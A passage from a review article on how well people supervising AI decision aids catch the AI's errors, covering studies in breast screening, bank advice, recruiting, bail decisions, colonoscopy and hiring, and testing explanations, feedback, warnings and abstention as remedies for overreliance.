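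This is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works at least as well as two radiologists, but we can learn little from it about whether the radiologists catch the AI's errors. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the comparison can't show whether the radiologists removed more of the program's errors than they added. An interval cancer in the AI group could be an AI error that the radiologist failed to catch, where the program scored the mammogram as low-risk and the only reader also overlooked the cancer. It could also be a cancer that the program correctly marked and the readers dismissed. The overall rates don't separate the two.

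The trial is also compatible with the laboratory results in which wrong AI suggestions badly misled radiologists. Wrong suggestions are much rarer in ordinary screening than in those experiments, so radiologists could miss most of them while the programme still found more cancers than before.

### Bankers who changed the advice but didn't improve it

Supervision may have value even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. Bankers saw a machine-learning model's advice on the loans and had the final say. They changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. They seem to have added errors that cost about as much as any they removed.

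In the second stage, customers made their own investment decisions, received advice, and decided again. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially on risky investments, and earned more as a result.

A third group received the joint advice with a label that mentioned only the banker. These customers followed it about as closely as those who knew an AI was involved, so customers were apparently not relying on the idea that a person and a machine would correct each other's mistakes. A further online experiment suggested that human involvement made the advice feel more trustworthy.

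That helped these customers because the advice was good. If a banker approves bad advice, her name on it could make customers more likely to lose money. An organisation that measures only customer satisfaction or uptake wouldn't notice the difference.

### Recruiters and a bias they couldn't see

Some AI errors can't be seen in any single case. Each of a recruiting program's recommendations may be defensible even if it recommends too few women overall. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, looked for such a bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates, which they may use or skip.

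The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, counting everyone with an available CV, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. To calculate the ratio for the AI alone, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
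| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the list by recruiters who used it | 0.791 |
| Found by those recruiters in their own later searches | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters made the AI's selection more balanced, and those who used its list ended up with the most balanced selection of all. The second finding is shakier. Recruiters chose for which vacancies to use the list, and the AI's own top candidates were already more balanced for those vacancies, with a ratio of 0.710. The published averages imply a ratio of roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. Most of the gap between 0.854 and 0.813 could therefore come from the kinds of job involved. (Kaya and Bogers give this gap as 0.063 in their text, but their averages differ by 0.041.)

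The portal hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters could hardly have been balancing the genders deliberately. They presumably judged the CVs by different standards from the AI's, which happened to produce a more even balance. Equal chances also don't show that the recruiters chose correctly, because the ratio ignores how well each person suited the job and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

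The Allegheny call workers had a similar effect. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had chosen the same number of cases by score alone, the county would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. With workers deciding, the rates were 62% and 53%. The gap between the two groups was 9 points both before and after the county introduced the tool, so the workers kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

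### What supervisors knew and what they found out later

The call workers had the clearest advantage over their AI, because they could look up the facts it had got wrong. Bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, yet most of them made worse decisions than it did. Extra information helps a supervisor catch errors only if she knows which parts matter. An out-of-state address and an officer's warning appear in the same report, for example, and only the better judges seem to have weighed them properly.

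Some errors are also much easier to see. A worker who opens a thick file can tell that a family has a history. Nothing in a defendant's file shows that a forecast is wrong, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Even if a defendant with a low risk score later commits a crime, the score may not have been wrong, since a few low-risk people will always offend. Recruiters faced an imbalance that showed up only when somebody added up thousands of selections.

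Few of these supervisors could learn reliably from their mistakes. If a judge releases someone who offends, she may hear about it, but she will never find out that a person she jailed would have behaved well. This could make an overcautious judge think her caution is justified. Call workers can find out when they were too cautious, because an investigation can show that a visit was unnecessary, but they learn nothing more about a case they close unless somebody reports the family again. At Jobindex, 71% of the candidates recruiters contacted never replied. In breast screening, further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more.

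The weaker judges' reaction to a violent crime by another judge's defendant suggests that occasional dramatic news is a poor substitute for regular feedback. A county could get better information by investigating a small random sample of the reports its workers close, including some that both the worker and the tool rated safe. Without such a sample, the county can't count the cases that both got wrong.

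## Why does a recommendation sway careful people, and does its influence outlast the AI?

Many people in these studies had professional training and knew that the AI could be wrong, so carelessness alone can't explain why its wrong recommendations influenced them. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, some well supported by experiments and others mostly theoretical. Which one is right matters because a reviewer who didn't look closely has a different problem from one who saw the error but was afraid to say so.

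### The recommendation becomes a starting point

Someone who sees an AI's answer before forming her own may check only whether it is acceptable, and stop once she decides that it is. The experiment with veterinary radiologists is the clearest evidence that order matters, because nothing else differed between the groups, and those who saw the AI's findings straight away agreed with them more. It doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from anchoring on the AI's answer and how much from attachment to one's own.

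A recommendation may also affect where people look. In the eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers, the AI's prompts changed the readers' gaze only when the prompts were wrong, according to Sánchez. The readers also found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Both findings fit the idea that advice steers the search for evidence, for instance by leading readers to spend less time on unmarked areas. This explanation is still only plausible, because the study had just ten readers and a test set full of AI errors.

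Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some believed it came from an AI and others from a human expert. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Part of what looks like automation bias is therefore probably the ordinary difficulty of ignoring an opinion after hearing it.

### An accurate AI makes checking seem less worthwhile

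Checking takes effort, and most of that effort achieves nothing if the AI is nearly always right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter deciding whether to interview an applicant. She can follow the AI without effort, or spend effort C examining the application herself, which in the model always reveals the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, she examines the application only when the chance that the AI has misled her is greater than C.

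Let C be 0.1. If an AI leaves a 20% chance of error on every application, the recruiter checks them all and every decision is right. If a better AI leaves a 5% chance, she checks none of them, because she gets 0.95 on average by following the AI and only 0.9 by checking. One decision in 20 is then wrong, so the better AI has led to worse decisions, although the recruiter acted sensibly both times. In Dell'Acqua's version, the chance of error varies between applicants, and a more accurate AI increases the share of applications that she doesn't check. Unjustified distrust even improves decisions in this model, because a recruiter who underrates the AI checks more.

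These results depend heavily on the assumption that checking never fails. If careful checking still left one decision in ten wrong, the better AI would again lead to better decisions.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those given an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

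The results in the table exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For the AI groups, the figures for time and right decisions are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s | 18.8 s |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
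| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 50% longer on each application than the other recruiters. This is good evidence that people look harder when they know their AI is less accurate. The evidence that a good AI makes people lazy is weaker, since recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent about as long on each application, and opened about as many sections of each CV, as those with no AI.

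Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that recruiters judged applicants better with the weaker AI, is also shaky. The two groups' shares of right decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on a ten-point score that also takes account of the recruiters' confidence, where recruiters with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 and the others about 7.2, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of it.

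The recruiters also didn't simply obey the AI. Those with the perfect AI had read that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, and they still rejected about 15% of them. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time scored about 11 points lower than they would have by always following it. The published averages imply that they overrode about half of its wrong recommendations and a little over a fifth of its right ones. (These are rough estimates. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the weaker AI caught about 95% of its errors, which seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time alone.) Reduced effort may explain why some errors get through, but it doesn't explain why the same people rejected so much good advice.

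### Rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

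Two changes could produce this pattern. A person who rarely finds anything may give up each search sooner. She may also want stronger evidence before she says something is there, because she has learned that it usually isn't. The second change reduces false alarms as well as catches, so it can be reasonable when there is rarely anything to find.

The supervisor of a good AI has few errors to find. If she responded to AI errors as the volunteers responded to tools, she would catch 93% of them with an AI that erred half the time, but 70% with one that erred in 1% of cases. These figures are not a forecast, because a wrong recommendation may look just like a right one, while a tool in a suitcase has a familiar shape. A supervisor also sees the AI's answer, and the volunteers had no such answer to look at.

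Dell'Acqua's experiment can't settle the matter because it compared AIs with error rates of about 25% and 15%, so errors weren't rare with either one, and the recruiters knew the rates in advance. The prevalence effect is well established in visual search, and it probably applies to radiologists who look for findings that an AI has missed. It could plausibly affect other kinds of supervision too, but that still needs a direct test.

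### Being wrong alone can cost more

A person may also notice that a recommendation looks wrong and follow it anyway. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) explains this with a model in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against the algorithm's advice.

Take a judge who must release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone who would have behaved well does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who goes on to offend does 4. To keep expected harm as low as possible, she should release anyone whose chance of offending is no more than

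1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant and he offends, she will face criticism that costs her another 5 units. She therefore releases him only if his chance of offending is no more than

1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

After weighing the recommendation and everything she has seen in court, she puts this defendant's chance at 15%. She would release him if only the harm to other people and to him counted, but she jails him to protect herself. Her estimate already includes whatever useful information the recommendation gave her. The recommendation changes her decision because it also makes a mistaken release worse for her.

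McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for an extra penalty when a judge jails someone against a recommendation to release. In practice, this penalty may be smaller than the one for releasing someone against a recommendation to jail, because nobody can show that a person in jail would have behaved well outside it. The difference would push judges towards caution, and they would resist needlessly harsh recommendations less than needlessly lenient ones.

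The extra penalty could come from institutions, for example if an override triggers an audit or a public scandal. It could also come from the judge's own feelings. People generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation may determine what they count as a loss. In both cases, the judge's decisions depend less on information that only she has.

This is a theory, and the paper doesn't measure how large the extra cost is. The theory fits Albright's account of why recommendations of leniency changed bail decisions, and the legal worries of two radiologists in the aneurysm study. But the law doesn't always favour the person who follows the advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after accepting a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article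 reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have played a part.

Fear of blame is a plausible reason for professionals to follow advice they doubt, though nobody knows how often it is the deciding one. It can't be the whole explanation, since anonymous participants in online experiments also follow wrong advice, and nobody will hold them responsible. When people do follow wrong advice out of fear of blame, training them to recognise errors won't help, because they have already recognised the error.

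### The same cases can be hard for both

A supervisor can also miss errors because she would have made the same mistakes herself, even if she isn't lazy, afraid or biased. Suppose that 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard. Working alone, the supervisor is right on 95% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. An AI makes ten errors, two on easy cases and eight on hard ones.

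Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes and the AI's have nothing in common except the difficulty of the cases. She would correct about 3.5 of the AI's ten errors, or 35%, even before its advice influenced her, and not the eight that her overall accuracy might suggest. Two of the errors are on easy cases, where she is right 95% of the time, and eight are on hard cases, where she is right 20% of the time.

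Real systems have produced this kind of overlap. Even without seeing the AI's answers, people did badly on the tutoring examples that GPT-4 mislabelled and on the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. Dell'Acqua told recruiters in their instructions that the imperfect AIs had made their mistakes on "close calls", which recruiters would presumably find difficult too. Shared difficulty is probably the best established of these explanations, because researchers can measure it by asking people to judge the cases the AI got wrong, without showing them its advice.

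The overlap depends on what causes the errors. The false zeros in Allegheny County, for example, were unrelated to how hard a family's case was. But when an AI fails because the evidence is faint or contradictory, the person checking it has the same evidence. Those are often the cases where an organisation most wants a second opinion.

### When following the AI is reasonable

Some people who follow wrong advice are reasoning well. Guo and colleagues' objection to hindsight implies that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of its recommendations are doubtful should follow all of them, even though her catch rate will then be zero.

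A low catch rate therefore shows that supervision has failed to stop errors, but it isn't evidence that reviewers are biased towards the AI. The failure is a problem for an organisation that relies on supervision, whether or not its reviewers are to blame. To show bias, a researcher needs a task in which people would clearly have done better to trust their own judgment.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, designed such a task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others the colours were reversed. Some participants also saw a coloured label above each image giving what they believed was an AI's diagnosis. The label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten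 that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

People who worked without the labels got about 6% of those ten images wrong and almost none of the others. They were much more accurate than the AI, so following it would have made them less accurate on average. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels got about a fifth of the ten images wrong. In the second, with 199 people recruited online, the figure was 35%.

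Ignorance of the AI's faults can't fully explain this, since 58% of the AI users in the second experiment said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice. Vicente and Matute suggest that the labels were more noticeable than the cells, and that participants settled on a general rule about following the labels instead of judging each one. The error rate also rose as the task went on, which could reflect habit, growing trust or tiredness. The experiments provide good evidence that an AI can mislead people who could easily have found the right answer, although the participants rejected most of the wrong labels.

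### Errors that continued after the AI was gone

In another stage of the second experiment, everyone classified 25 more images without the AI. People who had used it earlier still made its characteristic mistake, misclassifying 18% of the difficult type of image. That was about half their earlier error rate but well above the 5% among people who had never used it.

In a third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, in different orders, and were told clearly when it was on and off. Those who started with it got 37% of the critical images wrong, then 33% after it went off, a drop too small to rule out chance. Those who started without it got 7% wrong, then 37% once it came on. Vicente and Matute had expected practice without the AI to protect people from its errors, but it didn't.

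Vicente and Matute repeated the removal test in the last of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). In it, 243 people did nearly the same task, and one group never had the AI's help. This time the AI was wrong about images with 60% dark cells. The table compares error rates on the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | While using the AI | After the AI went off | People who hadn't used it |
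|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, without a warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |

After subtracting the mistakes people make anyway, between just under half and almost nine tenths of the additional errors continued once the AI was gone. In the 2026 experiment, another group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Their error rate was 32% with the AI and 15% after it was turned off. The unwarned group's error rate after it was turned off was higher, at 24%, but that difference could be due to chance.

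People who have relied on an AI may continue to make errors without it because they need time to start paying full attention again, or because they learned a faulty rule from its labels. Results from images that were exactly half dark and half light favour the second explanation. These images had no right answer and had never appeared with a recommendation. In the second experiment of 2023, former AI users classified 2.9 of five such images in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 among people who hadn't used it. In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. Slow recovery of attention doesn't readily explain why people would err in one particular direction, but it may still have contributed, since error rates fell in two of the three experiments once the AI was turned off.

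The effect appears reliably in this task, but the same two researchers ran all of these experiments with almost the same materials. A study by an independent team using a different task would be a much stronger test. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, which goes beyond its evidence. Participants worked through only 25 or 40 images without the AI, immediately after using it, and the whole 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. Most participants were also new to the task, whereas a pathologist with 20 years of practice has many other cases to weigh against an AI's bad examples.

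Learning from an AI isn't harmful in itself, and the English GPs whose first estimates drifted towards QCancer's may well have benefited. It is most dangerous to learn from an AI when someone has no other way to find out the answer.

### How a slight human bias grows

AI systems often get their biases from people. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a small human bias grew when it passed through an AI and then influenced other people.

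Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

The amplification came from noise in the training data. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels but switched enough of them to create a 3-point bias, it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad. If the images barely help predict the label, a network makes the fewest mistakes by always guessing the more common one. Human judgements are noisier than the mostly accurate labels but less noisy than the random ones, so the network exaggerated their bias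 without calling every set sad.

A new group of participants then did the task with the network as an adviser. They answered, saw its answer and could then change their own. When it disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Even the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for each set shifted toward "more sad". They had called 49.9% of the sets more sad before the network was introduced, compared with an average of 56.3% while working with it and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

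Participants' bias did not grow in this way when they saw other people's answers and knew the source. It did grow when Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's, but less than when participants knew the answers came from an AI. The network's influence therefore came partly from its stronger and more consistent bias and partly from participants knowing that it was an AI.

This experiment shows that an AI can influence judgements that people make before seeing its advice. Participants kept seeing the AI's answers after every set, so the experiment doesn't test whether the influence outlasts the AI. The researchers also didn't train a second network on the more biased judgements, so the experiment covers only one turn of the feedback loop in the paper's title. The task left people unusually open to influence, because they had only half a second to average 12 faces. Glickman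 and Sharot point out that learning from the network would be rational for someone who believed it was better at the task. That defence is much more convincing here than in the cell-counting experiments, where people could see the right answer for themselves.

### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

An AI that gives good advice could still leave people worse at working alone if they stop practising the skill it replaces. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

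In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors had performed without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Sánchez reviews the study in detail.

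The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. If the software caused this, the loss would be serious, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer.

The study's design can't show that using the software caused the drop in adenoma detection. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using it, and the study didn't compare them with similar centres that went without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else at the centres may have changed at the same time. The season may also have affected the result, since each period lasted only three months. For these reasons, Sánchez classes the result as an early signal. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and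 found no other study that had measured a loss of skill directly.

The software could still be worth using even if doctors lost some of their unaided skill. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar tools raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 14 and 9 percentage points while in use. A clinic that always ran the software might still find more adenomas than it used to. But no software marks every adenoma, and a doctor whose own detection has declined will probably miss more of the unmarked ones, though Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure this.

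What a clinic should do also depends on the explanation. The doctors may have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, in which case they would need practice to regain it. Or they may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, and a few weeks without it might restore their old habits. Three months of examinations can't show which happened.

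## Which changes to the way people review AI advice reduce overreliance?

An organisation whose reviewers let too many AI errors through can change what the reviewers see and when they see it. Researchers have tested giving reviewers explanations, feedback and warnings, and having them answer before seeing the AI's advice or without ever seeing it.

Judging such a measure takes two numbers, the change in the catch rate and the change in the false override rate. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases, and a stern warning makes reviewers override 10 percentage points more of its recommendations, right and wrong alike. In 1,000 cases they catch 10 more of the 100 errors but overturn 90 more of the 900 right recommendations. Overreliance has fallen, and there are 80 more wrong decisions. If e is the AI's error rate, a measure lowers the total number of errors only if

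e × (rise in catch rate) > (1 − e) × (rise in false override rate)

A change that only makes people more sceptical of AI advice leads them to reject both wrong and correct advice more often, and one that only makes them more trusting lowers both rates. Helping people tell good advice from bad can improve one rate without worsening the other.

### Explanations

In theory, a reviewer who sees an AI's reasons can notice when those reasons are bad. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested this in a hiring task. Across five online experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees played a recruiter filling a management post. Each read 16 CVs, half of which met a list of criteria, and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Most participants also saw a verdict on each CV from a supposed prescreening,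 which was right for 75% of the CVs, while a control group saw no verdicts. The researchers chose at random which CVs got a wrong verdict, so these were no harder to judge than the others.

Three of the experiments tested explanations. In two of them, a heatmap coloured the words most important to the supposed AI's verdict. In the third, charts showed how fully the applicant met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of right decisions. The columns for right and wrong verdicts combine people who saw explanations with people who didn't.

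| Explanation | No verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | All verdicts, unexplained | All verdicts, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Heatmap, different time limit | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Charts | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |

Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Participants caught 61% to 63% of them but overrode 22% to 23% of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was about a point below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. Explanations raised overall accuracy by less than two points, and Cecil and colleagues found that they did not reduce overreliance, even though participants could have checked each verdict against the CV in front of them. Participants rated the wrong verdicts they followed about as highly in quality as the right ones they followed, so asking reviewers how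 good the advice was wouldn't have exposed the overreliance.

Written explanations from language models are more persuasive than heatmaps and can move the two rates further. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can interpret images. The table shows how much accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

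| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations reduced needless overrides by 4.8 points more than the prediction alone did, but they also reduced the catch rate by 6.5 points more. Total accuracy still rose by 2.9 points more with the explanations because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, though the differences in overall accuracy between formats could be due to chance. Explanations might therefore suit someone who cares only about total accuracy, but someone who relies on people to catch the AI's errors should leave them out.

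Some of the wrong explanations were easy to believe. GPT-4V described one harmless but unusual mole as having two halves that didn't match, a warning sign of melanoma. A layperson looking at an irregular mole would probably see what the text described.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in each photograph. Without the AI, their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases. They lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw, but they had very little to lose, so these results don't show that they often caught the AI's errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the small loss to the physicians' expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more in the same task, which supports that view.

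When people screened real proposals, written reasons also made them follow AI advice more often but did not improve their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people decide which of 48 proposals should advance. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the screeners were experts, and the proposals came from a 2024 competition on health equity. One group worked alone, one saw GPT-4's recommendations, and one saw the recommendations with written reasons.

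The researchers' accounts differ on whether advice with reasons was better than no advice. Their 2025 abstract reports that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than unaided screening. In the later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. The reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, apparently because people read the text instead of checking the proposal. The panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a medical diagnosis, since a proposal that the experts liked may still fail. In both versions, though, adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice, but their decisions were no better than with unexplained advice.

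Making AI explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people decided about as accurately with explanations, whether more or less persuasive, as with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

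Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations did this only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), reports that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cited sources or visibly contradicted itself. Explanations alone could make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because a fluent explanation can make a claim feel settled without helping the reader check it.

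### Feedback on results

People might learn which explanations to trust if they found out afterwards whether the AI had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included a condition with such feedback.

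The table gives the estimated synergy in Hedges' g, where a positive figure means that people and AI together outperformed whichever did better alone.

| Condition | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

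Fairly strong evidence links explanations without feedback to poor joint performance. The estimate for explanations with feedback is promising, but it comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

These are comparisons between studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, such as ones people can improve at quickly. Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each of the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect never changed. That makes it less likely that one of those features explains the effect, but they rightly call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

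Higher synergy also doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who got feedback relied more on an AI after it had repeatedly been right. People who get feedback about a good AI mostly learn that it is good. They will then reject less of its correct advice, which raises the total score, but they may also follow more of its rare mistakes.

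An experimenter can tell reviewers the right answer after every case, but few workplaces could. Reviewers could still be told the results when experts re-examine a sample of their cases, although that feedback would be slower and less complete.

### General and specific warnings

A warning that the AI can make mistakes is easy to add but seems to do little. Of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often whether or not they had seen the notice that it can make mistakes. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods it gave them. Vicente and Matute's warning made little difference while people were using the AI. Telling GPs about QCancer's good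 record did not detectably change their referrals.

Stronger information about accuracy can change behaviour. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed an AI more when they read that it was highly accurate and less when they read that it wasn't, though its actual accuracy was the same throughout. An organisation can therefore make its staff trust an AI more or less, but this doesn't help them decide which recommendations to reject.

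Telling reviewers where the AI tends to fail could reduce overreliance. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 photographs, and 80 of those errors are among the 200 blurred ones. A reviewer who would be right about 80% of both the blurred and the clear photographs on her own can use this knowledge in different ways.

| What the reviewer does | AI errors caught | Right advice overridden | Wrong decisions |
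|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Ignores the AI every time | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 200 |
| Judges only the blurred photographs herself | 64 of 100 | 24 of 900 | 60 |

Her eyesight is the same in the last row, but she relies on it only where the AI is weak. The AI gets 60% of those photographs right, so the warning reduces mistakes only if she gets more than 60% of them right herself.

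Blanchard and colleagues cite one set of experiments, covering three areas, in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. They consider this approach promising but say it has had little testing. The organisation also has to know where its AI fails, so the descriptions can't include a fault like the false zeros in Allegheny County until somebody discovers it.

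### AI that withholds its advice

An AI could withhold doubtful advice instead of flagging it. If the AI in the example gave no advice on blurred photographs and the reviewer followed it on the rest, she would never see the 80 worst recommendations and would again make 60 wrong decisions.

Whether abstention works in practice depends partly on how people treat the advice they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. Others received it on only some decisions and were clearly told that the AI was selective. In fact, the researchers had chosen at random when the AI would abstain, and its advice was equally good in both groups.

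People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing advice against your own confident opinion is tiring, so fewer recommendations leave experts with more patience for each. Self-described experts became less likely to accept advice as the experiment went on, but the decline was smaller with the selective AI than with the one that always advised.

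All the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so the change being tested could reduce only needless overrides. An exploratory analysis suggests that it did so among the experts and made their decisions more accurate. The experiment can't show how the change affects the catch rate, which might fall. In the photograph example, the AI still gives wrong advice on 20 of the 800 clear images, and a reviewer who has heard that it gives advice only when it has something useful to offer may be even less inclined to question it.

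When the AI abstains, people also have to judge the hardest cases without its help. That may be right when they judge those cases better than the AI does, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists, but not when the evidence is too poor for either to judge well.

### Answering first, or asking for advice

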